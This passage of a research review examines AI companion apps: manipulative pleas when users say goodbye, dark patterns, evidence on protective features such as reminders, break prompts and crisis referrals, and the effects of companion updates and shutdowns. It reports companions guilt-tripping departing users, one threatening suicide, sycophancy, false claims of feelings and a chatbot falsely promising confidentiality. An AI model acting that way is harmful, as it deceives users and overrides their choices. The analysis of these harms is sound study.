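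The histories show that coaxing also happens outside romantic chats. ChatGPT often praised a question, answered it, and then offered something more, such as other ways to cook potatoes. Such an offer is useful to some people and easy to decline, so it is a much weaker example of coaxing than a plea from a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, provides a broader catalogue. It lists 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots, selected from published lists of dark patterns in other technologies, and groups them into five areas: data and memory, misleading information, lost autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend. Some of these patterns don't require conversation. Replika, for instance, rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and users can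 spend the rewards on clothes for their companion.

The catalogue works best as a checklist of patterns to look for, since it includes some that nobody has yet found in a real chatbot. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence of companies deliberately targeting users at vulnerable moments, but they include this pattern because chatbots make it possible. They also note that users may welcome some patterns, such as role-play, if they choose them.

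### From causes to harms

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* traces harmful traits back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. It covers 18 traits, four of them in detail, and links them to a common set of causes that includes commercial incentives, misaligned training objectives, training data that expresses the trait, and designing companions to be believable.

By its definition, a companion harms people if they are worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison matters for clinging goodbyes, because a lonely user may be better off with a pleading companion than with none, but the pleading still harms that user if the same companion would have been better for them without it.

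One of the four main traits is high attachment anxiety, meaning that the companion behaves as though it fears abandonment. The table shows how the framework applies when a companion pleads with a user who says goodbye, and which of the hypothesised links have some support from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

| Proposed link | Standing |
|---|---|
| Training for engagement makes a companion plead | Hypothesis for any particular app |
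| Human dialogue in the training data makes a companion plead | Hypothesis |
| Pleading keeps people in the conversation | Supported by an experiment, among strangers |
| Pleading reduces autonomy | Partly supported, since most people who stayed repeated that they were leaving |
| Pleading damages users' emotional well-being | Hypothesis |
| Pleading weakens relationships with other people | Hypothesis |

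Researchers know that a companion app's plea to stay keeps users in the conversation longer. Explanations of why apps produce these pleas, and of how months of them affect a person, are still conjecture.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers a theory of how the later harms might arise. Psychologists distinguish attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, from caregiving, which leads them to comfort others. A companion that seems distressed at a goodbye engages both, because to leave, the user has to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who appears to need help. De Freitas suggests that people may then withdraw from friends because their care is going to the companion. He also suggests that older people who have lost those they used to look after may be especially susceptible.

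If the theory is right, making people more attached to a companion should strengthen the effect of its pleas, and feeling responsible for the companion should help explain why heavy users see less of other people. Nobody has tested either prediction. The existing experiment offers little support for the theory, because "I exist solely for you" held people for less time than any other tactic and guilt explained none of the effects. But that may be because the participants were strangers to the companion, Jessie, and so didn't feel responsible for it.

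A companion can also hold users without sending manipulative messages when they try to leave. Human relationships end when people move, drift apart or die, but a companion can continue indefinitely, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* treats this lack of natural endpoints as a separate trait. It quotes a Replika user who realised that the companion existed only as long as the account did, and who worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. The Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s, suggests one possible remedy. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left. Designers could write a similarly happy ending for a companion, though a user who has grown to love it may not want one.

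### Design, training or imitation

A companion may plead with a user to stay because someone at the company intended it, because training produced the behavior by accident, or because the model is writing what a character in a story would say. De Freitas and colleagues leave this open, though they write that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, which suggests intent. Chen and Hiniker likewise conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto users", but they studied the companions' messages, not their development.

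In the audit, Flourish shows that a companion built on a language model need not try to keep users from leaving. Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to design choices, even where nobody planned a particular reply. But the testers talked to different characters on different apps, and popular characters may be popular because they are dramatic. The companion that threatened suicide in Chen and Hiniker's study was a character another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. Its threat may have come from the character description, in which case the platform failed by letting the fiction continue when the woman wanted to leave.

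Replika's 31% is harder to attribute to characters made by other users, because the testers created a new profile each time. Chai says it trained its models to prolong conversations, yet its 13.5% was the lowest rate among the five commercial apps that tried to keep users from leaving, so training for engagement can't fully explain the ranking. Such training might still raise the rate within each app, and Chai's models may keep users talking in ways that a test of goodbyes would miss.

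Telling the three origins apart would require access to the companies' systems. Deliberate design should leave written evidence, such as a persona instruction to sound hurt when users leave, or staff messages discussing the idea. If such an instruction causes the pleading, deleting it while keeping the same model should largely stop the pleading. To detect a side effect of training, testers could compare versions of the model saved before and after engagement training, giving both the same neutral persona and sending both the same goodbyes. More pleading in the later version would suggest that the training contributed to it.

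If imitation is the cause, pleading should already appear in the earlier version, and its rate should depend heavily on the character, with a brooding vampire pleading more often than a librarian. Two hundred goodbyes per version would be enough to distinguish a rate of 13% from one of 26%, but not to detect small changes. The causes can also combine. For example, a model may first learn pleading from novels, and engagement training may then reinforce it.

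Whether a tactic was written into the prompt or learned by the model matters for choosing a remedy, since deleting a line from a prompt won't undo learned behavior. It matters less for responsibility once a company knows what its product does. A company that finds its companion pleading with 59% of departing users and doesn't change it has decided to keep that behavior.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

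De Freitas and colleagues define the tactics they studied as messages that appeal to a specific emotion, come after the user has clearly signalled an intention to leave, and are meant to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. The first two features are easy to check, but the third, which matters most morally, is the hardest to judge from a transcript.

A companion might respond to "good night" with "Before you go, did you take your tablets?" The message comes after a goodbye, delays the user and plays on worry, but few people would object if the user had asked for the reminder. The definition could exclude this case only because the message serves an intention the user already had, so a reviewer needs to know what the user wanted as well as what the companion wrote.

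Whether users enjoy the extra conversation is a useful clue to whether a tactic is acceptable, but it doesn't settle the question. Someone may happily stay up until 3 a.m. because of a series of cliffhangers and regret it at work. A person in crisis may resent a companion that urges them to keep talking until help arrives, even though the companion would be right to do it.

Knowing that they are talking to software is also not enough to stop users from responding socially, for example by returning a kindness, as Joshi and colleagues note. Michal Luria, who co-wrote *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that a chatbot is an AI. A reminder would therefore tell most users something they already know.

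A more practical test is whether a reply would still work if the companion added the true reason for sending it. "Did you take your tablets? You asked me to check" still works because it already gives the reason. "Please don't leave, I need you" would stop working if the companion added that the model doesn't need company and that the app does better when people stay. The same plea passes in a role-play where an adult has asked for a possessive vampire, because the user already knows why the character pleads.

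The curiosity hook also fails the test, because it holds the user by withholding information, which serves no purpose of theirs. The companion may have something useful to add when the user says goodbye, such as that their interview starts at nine and not at ten, but it could simply say so. A rule against hooks can therefore still let a companion pass on something useful after a goodbye, provided that it says all of it in one message.

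## Features meant to protect users, and what experiments show about them

A companion that never pleads with users can still mislead them or become the only one they confide in. Companies and lawmakers have responded with protective features, such as reminders that the system is not human and referrals to crisis lines. The strongest experimental evidence is about a companion's general manner, such as how warm or agreeable it is. Notices and pop-ups are the easiest features to add, but the evidence on them is mostly indirect.

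### Reminders that the system is not human

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI is a way of being honest with them. The reminder can be a permanent label, a notice that appears at intervals, or a message from the companion itself. Some US states now require these reminders.

Supporters argue that reminding users that a chatbot is not human prevents deception, which can be dangerous. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, cites the case of a cognitively impaired man who died after falling on his way to meet a chatbot. The chatbot had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York.

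Many supporters also think a label alone is too weak. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) point to the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot, in which people attribute emotions to a program even though they know what it is. Frei and Sparzynski want companies to tell users that a companion has no consciousness and cannot return their affection.

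Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo oppose routinely reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot, in a February 2026 opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know this, and that knowing it does not stop them from growing attached. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed fit this description, since they formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities.

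Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more. According to the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that what people confide lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

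Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious worry is that a reminder will hurt someone who is already isolated. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, described being sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts, because a user might imagine death as a way to join the companion. They cite a young person's final message expressing this wish.

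The evidence supports some steps of this argument better than others. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 1,894 people rated human listeners as more judgmental than AI, by 0.71 standard deviations. This supports the claim about why people confide in AI, but it does not show that a reminder makes them confide more. The warning about suicide rests on a single message, which cannot establish that reminders cause harm. Laestadius calls finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority", so the critics also regard the question as open.

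The two sides disagree most sharply about timing. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where the illusion is strongest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in those conversations. As a compromise, a companion could explain what it is at the start, answer truthfully whenever users ask, and correct any false belief they express about it. It would correct a man planning to visit it in New York, but would not interrupt a grieving user who has expressed no such belief.

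The wording of reminders that a chatbot isn't human also matters. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps friends and relatives reminisce together and includes playful reminders such as "I have been enjoying wandering my virtual garden!" The line gently signals that the chatbot isn't human, but it also gives the false impression that the chatbot has been enjoying something.

### Limits on claims to have feelings

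Luria proposes removing the cues that make a companion seem human, instead of correcting that impression. A companion can support someone without writing "I also feel that way sometimes", adding a well-timed "hmm" or claiming to enjoy the conversation. Leaving these out serves honesty and also users' autonomy, because, as Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* explains, users can feel responsible for a companion that appears to need care.

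A company can apply the limit through instructions or training and check it by rating the chatbot's replies. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, has suitable categories for this, including replies that make the chatbot seem more human and replies that resist a user's attempt to treat it as human.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's identity and the emotion it expressed. High emotional expression raised participants' affective empathy (how far they shared the chatbot's apparent feelings) from 3.26 to 4.77, about one standard deviation, and their cognitive empathy (how well they understood those feelings) from 2.96 to 3.58. Giving the chatbot a human identity raised cognitive empathy only from 3.15 to 3.39.

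Expressed emotion had a larger effect on cognitive empathy than a human identity did. This suggests that labeling a companion as an AI will do little to reduce users' empathy if the companion keeps describing its loneliness. Empathy for a chatbot could make its pleas to stay harder to refuse, though the empathy is not harmful in itself.

A limit on companions' false claims to have feelings fails if designers remove warmth as well. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* summarises research in which chatbots prompted to be friendly and caring reduced loneliness more than general assistants did, and users' sense of being heard explained much of the difference. Attention to the user's life may preserve that benefit without the false claims. An experiment lasting several weeks could show whether users lose anything when an attentive companion stops claiming to feel.

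### Limits on how strongly a companion seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of making a chatbot more relationship-seeking. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. When they multiplied the vector by a larger number, the model joked, simulated emotion, made up personal experiences and showed more interest in the user. Multiplying by a negative number made it more formal and distant.

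The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings, from −1 to +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The table compares the relationship-seeking settings with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six measures use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
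|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (not significant) |

People liked the relationship-seeking versions more and became more attached to them, but were no better off. Mood did improve slightly more after conversations with these versions, but the improvement shrank over the month. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm over four weeks was probably small.

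Liking and attachment also diverged. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher on engagement. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points, because people had tired of them and warmed to the reserved versions. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, whereas in good human relationships mutual understanding deepens even as novelty fades.

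The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. If the conversations are also emotional instead of political, the estimate is one more for every 11. These figures describe trends in people's ratings, not diagnoses. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

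Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and the +1 setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. A company that tuned its companion by short-term ratings would probably end up near the setting that also produces the most attachment. Among participants who chose to say a final goodbye, 15.8% felt worse afterwards at the coldest setting, −1, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. A default near zero, which adds no push in either direction, looks safer than either extreme.

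Reminding users that a companion is an AI does not contradict the belief that it is conscious, because someone can accept that it is software and still come to think that it feels. In the experiment, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were more inclined after a month to believe that AI is actually conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. Most participants still did not believe this, and a single conversation had no such effect.

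Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied how readily a chatbot agreed with people. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. Users of the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with people.

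A comparison effect may explain this. People felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral version but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, though the researchers could not randomise how understood people felt.

A company that limits agreement will lose some users, at least at first. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

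### Prompts to take a break

A break prompt interrupts a long session to suggest stopping, and a usage limit ends the session or blocks the next one. Both are meant to support users' autonomy by helping them stop when, on reflection, they would want to. Proponents usually argue that heavy users do worse, often citing a trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of voice or conversation type on any of these outcomes.

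This result does not rule out small effects. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, by the same 16/d² rule that applies to well-being surveys. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in, but this is a correlation. If loneliness drove the heavy use, a usage limit would take away a comfort without reducing the loneliness. Researchers would have to assign limits at random to find out whether they help. ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* lists usage limits among the safeguards that the Stanford team that surveyed Character.AI users is considering.

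Time limits also seem poorly suited to preventing attachment. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent at most about three hours and 20 minutes with their chatbot over the month, and differences in attachment still emerged. A cap of one hour a day would never have affected them. Limits may do more to protect sleep and time for other things.

Prompts can easily fail because people may dismiss them unread, as they do with repeated cookie notices. A timer may also interrupt someone who is describing a crisis. A better design would let users choose a stopping time in advance, have the companion wind down the conversation around then, and suspend the limit when there are signs of danger.

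### User control of memory and unprompted messages

Letting users view, edit and delete a companion's memory protects their privacy and that of people they talk about. Kirk and colleagues tested whether less memory also leads to less attachment by giving only some participants' chatbots access to earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. Memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the AI or on their well-being, but it did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and more conscious (4.5 points).

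A chatbot's relationship-seeking manner can partly substitute for memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no access to past chats, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt increasingly understood over three weeks even though the researchers reset the chat history after every conversation. A company therefore shouldn't present the option to turn off memory as protection against dependence. But the experiments lasted only weeks, and a companion that remembers three years of someone's life might create stronger dependence.

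Control over unprompted messages supports users' autonomy by letting them decide when a conversation starts. The review *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations* found four articles that favoured letting chatbots contact people first, for instance with reminders. In a romantic relationship, unprompted messages can seem like a sign of need. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought that an emotionally invested companion might be afraid of being ignored, and gave the example of their own companion, which sometimes sent a few messages unprompted.

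Companions could reasonably be required to keep such messages off until the user turns them on, and then to let the user choose their times and purposes. This doesn't protect the user if the companion keeps asking them to turn the messages on.

### Encouragement to contact people

A companion can support a user's relationships outside the app by encouraging her to contact people. It can ask whether she has told her sister about a problem, or help her write the message. The review of mental health chatbots suggests naming a trusted person in advance for emergencies. Chen and Hiniker describe a companion that did roughly the opposite. When a woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, it said they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her.

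Experiments suggest that talking to an AI can itself make people prefer AI, so encouragement to turn to other people has to counteract that effect. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally wanted a person. The team also analysed data from the OpenAI and MIT trial, where preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal.

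Agreeable conversations can also leave people feeling that they have talked enough. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 participants discuss a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt less need to talk further (0.26 standard deviations) and expected to work harder to be understood (0.18). A suggestion to call a friend may therefore come too late if the companion makes it only at the end of a long, soothing conversation.

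The suggestion can also be useless or hurtful. "Talk to someone you trust" doesn't help a person who has just said they have nobody, and "talk to your family" may be dangerous advice for someone whose family is abusive. Since many people expect humans to judge them, a companion could instead ask what makes a conversation difficult and help the user rehearse the first sentence.

### Responses to a crisis

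Crisis responses are meant to protect users' emotional safety by looking for signs that a user may be suicidal, then providing a helpline number or urging them to contact someone. In older tests, systems failed to recognise danger or replied badly to it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and over half the replies were unhelpful or risky. Participants in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa recognised crises too slowly and needed users to state the danger directly.

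Current models handle the first reply much better, but many stop referring users to help once users refuse it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused up to ten referrals, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply.

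Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five product lines for which the researchers tested two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

A model can keep repeating a referral without checking on the user's safety, however. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna came closer to doing both. It kept referring the user through about eight refusals on average, and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

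The chatbots urged users to get outside help in 8,818 replies, but they asked why the user was refusing it in only 2% of them. Such reasons are central to suicide-prevention training for laypeople, since someone may fear the cost of care, a hospital stay or a parent finding out.

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. When a user declined help and asked to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about safety, and its warmth may well help someone get through the night. But it accepts the role of main confidant when the user most needs other people, and it promises to remain available, which no company can guarantee.

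Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions that a companion app would add, so a chatbot playing a devoted partner might do better or worse. Their simulated user also refused in the same words every time, whereas real people hesitate and explain themselves. The researchers do not know how persistent a chatbot should be. Until someone tests that with real users, it would be sensible to require a companion to respond to a refusal by asking about immediate safety and what makes help hard to accept, then to raise the referral again later in the conversation.

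### Companions as practice for human relationships

Several of these features reflect the view that a companion should prepare people for human relationships, not replace those relationships. Linthicum identifies this as a central theme of the Stanford workshop. Axios compares such companions to "training wheels" and cites a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a specialised chatbot. Attachment theory gives the view some support. It describes a secure base as a relationship that makes someone feel safe enough to explore the world, and a companion that served as one would make its users more willing to approach other people.

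Whether practice with a companion carries over to relationships with people is uncertain. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers using companions to rehearse relationships, but also relationships with companions that came to replace contact with people and led to dependence. A companion that always agrees is a poor rehearsal partner, because friends sometimes disagree. Useful practice would include some disagreement and misunderstanding, which many users would find less pleasant. A company that claims its companion provides practice should be able to show that users later have more or better contact with people, since confidence in talking to the companion is weak evidence of that.

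*Remini* supports users' relationships more directly, with a chatbot that joins a group chat and prompts people who already know each other to share memories. This avoids much of the risk that the chatbot will replace human relationships, but it requires the user to have someone to invite.

The practice view as a whole has the same difficulty. Stanford HAI reports that people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. That makes them the group most in need of human contact, but they may also be the least able to find it. A housebound widower whose friends have died may not need to rehearse conversation, and a companion that keeps directing him to other people could make him feel that he is using it wrongly.

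AI support may not serve isolated people as well as human support would. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, only people who had chosen AI rated its support above a human's. Those who turn to an AI companion because nobody else is available may resemble the participants who wanted a person and got an AI. For them, a weekly call from a volunteer might do more good than a better AI companion, and a company could help arrange the calls.

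Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much intimacy a companion should allow and when protecting an adult becomes paternalism. The answer may depend on whether the user has friends they could turn to. A more reserved companion may leave room for those friendships, but it takes comfort away from a user who has no such friends without replacing it. A company usually can't tell from messages which situation a user is in, so the companion should ask users what they want from it, suggest realistic ways to connect with other people, and keep supporting those who decline.

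## When a companion changes or shuts down

A companion can support a user only while the company keeps it running and recognisable. Users recognise a companion by what it remembers, how it talks and what it will do with them. The company controls all three because it stores the memories, picks the model and persona, and decides which behaviour to permit. After a change of model, a companion may still know the name of a user's late mother but no longer joke about her cooking. The user may feel that a stranger now has her friend's memories, even though engineers would call the change an upgrade.

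De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that psychologists have found people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memory. If this also holds for companions, saving the chat history will protect only part of what a user is attached to. In one of the team's surveys, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app or a car, though less than a pet (64 versus 75 out of 100).

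### Replika's change of 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

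De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 Replika forum posts from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023. Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

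That fivefold rise starts from only four posts, and forum counts cannot show how many users suffered, because upset people may post more. However, when the team read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in a Replika, and 40 linked it to losing the Replika altogether.

The researchers then ran experiments with imagined updates. Among 320 users of various companion apps, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 if the companion turned cold and rejecting, and 8 if it stayed the same. An offer to restore the old version lowered expected mourning to 39 for the cold companion but raised it to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

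Improvements could also feel like losses. In another experiment, better language skills raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. When the improvement let the companion love 600 other users at once, expected mourning reached 40. These are predictions about imaginary updates, but they suggest that a company cannot judge an update's risk by whether it improves the technology.

### What people do after a closure

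Soulmate, another companion app, closed later in 2023 after about a week's notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Banks, who collected written responses from 58 users around the closure. Many described it as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The responses show how severe the loss can be, but people who choose to write about a closure are probably more attached than most, so the study can't establish how common such a loss is.

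Trying to recreate a companion can prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about chatbot relationships ending and found that people who thought they could get a companion back often kept trying to repair it. One person repeatedly loaded old conversations into new chats and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily, but they were presumably more ready to leave. The paper is also inconsistent about this group, because its summary table lists repeated repair attempts as one of their common responses.

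New rules on human-like AI services took effect in China on 15 July 2026. Around that date, several large platforms withdrew characters that users had created, and many users had to try moving their companions. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 discussions of these events on the social network RedNote. The rules covered termination notices and data copying but did not set a single procedure. Tencent's Yuanbao stopped displaying conversations once it had retired the character feature, whereas ByteDance said Doubao users could view and save theirs for another three months.

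Saved records did not reliably bring a companion back. One user moved a companion to another service and could still talk naturally with it about earlier conversations. Another user found the companion's manner so different after the move that it felt like losing a lover a second time. Some services stored the imported history but failed to use it when it was relevant. Rebuilding a companion on one's own computer gave users more control, but not everyone had the equipment or skill.

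### Comparing disruptions across platforms

Do and colleagues compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven withdrew a companion, a model or a whole service. Seven limited how much people could chat or how long their chats lasted, five narrowed what the companion would discuss, and four changed the underlying model. Two removed one way to reach the companion, such as an iPhone app, and one, at Replika, removed a feature.

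The researchers rated each event on four risks that a company could assess in advance. For 19 events they also analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the disruption to 14 days after. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as controls for background changes. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds of distress on day t = expected log-odds + θ + ψt

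The expected value continues the earlier trend, θ is the jump when the disruption begins, and ψ is the change in the daily trend. For suicidal language, the average jump was 0.109, which means the odds that a post contained such language rose by about 11.5% (e^0.109 ≈ 1.115). If 2% of posts had contained it before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%, so the average effect is uncertain. The odds of anxious language rose by 10%, and those of stressed language by 6%.

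The last column below compares the immediate jump in odds at high-risk and low-risk events.

| Risk | What a high rating means | Events rated high, of 30 | Extra immediate rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Users lose something that sustained the relationship | 22 | Suicidal language 46%, loneliness 35%, stress 12%, depression 10% |
| Transition-support deficit | The company offers no export, continued access, refund or similar help | 22 | Loneliness 49%, depression 8% |
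| Communication deficit | Users get no adequate information beforehand | 20 | None detected |
| Population vulnerability | The change directly affects a group such as children | 9 | None detected |

The extra loneliness after unsupported changes seems to have been brief. It began at 0.40 on the log-odds scale and shrank by 0.038 a day, so it would disappear in about ten days. Companies that offer exports may also handle changes better in other ways. Nineteen events are too few to separate four risks with confidence, so the last two rows do not show that warnings are useless or that children are unaffected. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the most attached.

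The sample also leans towards controversial events, because Do and colleagues included only those in which users lost all access or visibly objected. Their software classified the language of posts and did not diagnose anyone.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Do and colleagues cite an analysis by Lai, who found that some protesters relied on the model for practical tasks and others saw it as an irreplaceable companion. Users' judgments of the change also depended on whether they could still choose their model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

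Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who had an "entire AI family" in GPT-4o. The user realised that a newer model would have the family's memories, but "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with", so exporting the memories would not have helped.

GPT-4o is a hard case because the warmth its users missed was closely tied to its sycophancy. Restoring GPT-4o eased a real loss, but it also returned people to a riskier model than GPT-5.

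### The Character.AI bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. The next day it signed an agreement with Disney, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney's opening bid was $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, together with certain legal claims. The bid did not cover the app or users' chats.

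Later that month, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. They told the court on 14 October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The standard contract the company filed for bidders on 5 November contained none of these conditions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving a sale.

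On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and user data, at $10 million. The judge approved the choice on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. They said it covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the states quoted a privacy policy that told users the company did not sell personal information. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". The court has ordered an independent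 privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Users may also have relied on what the characters told them. When consumer groups tested the platform, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

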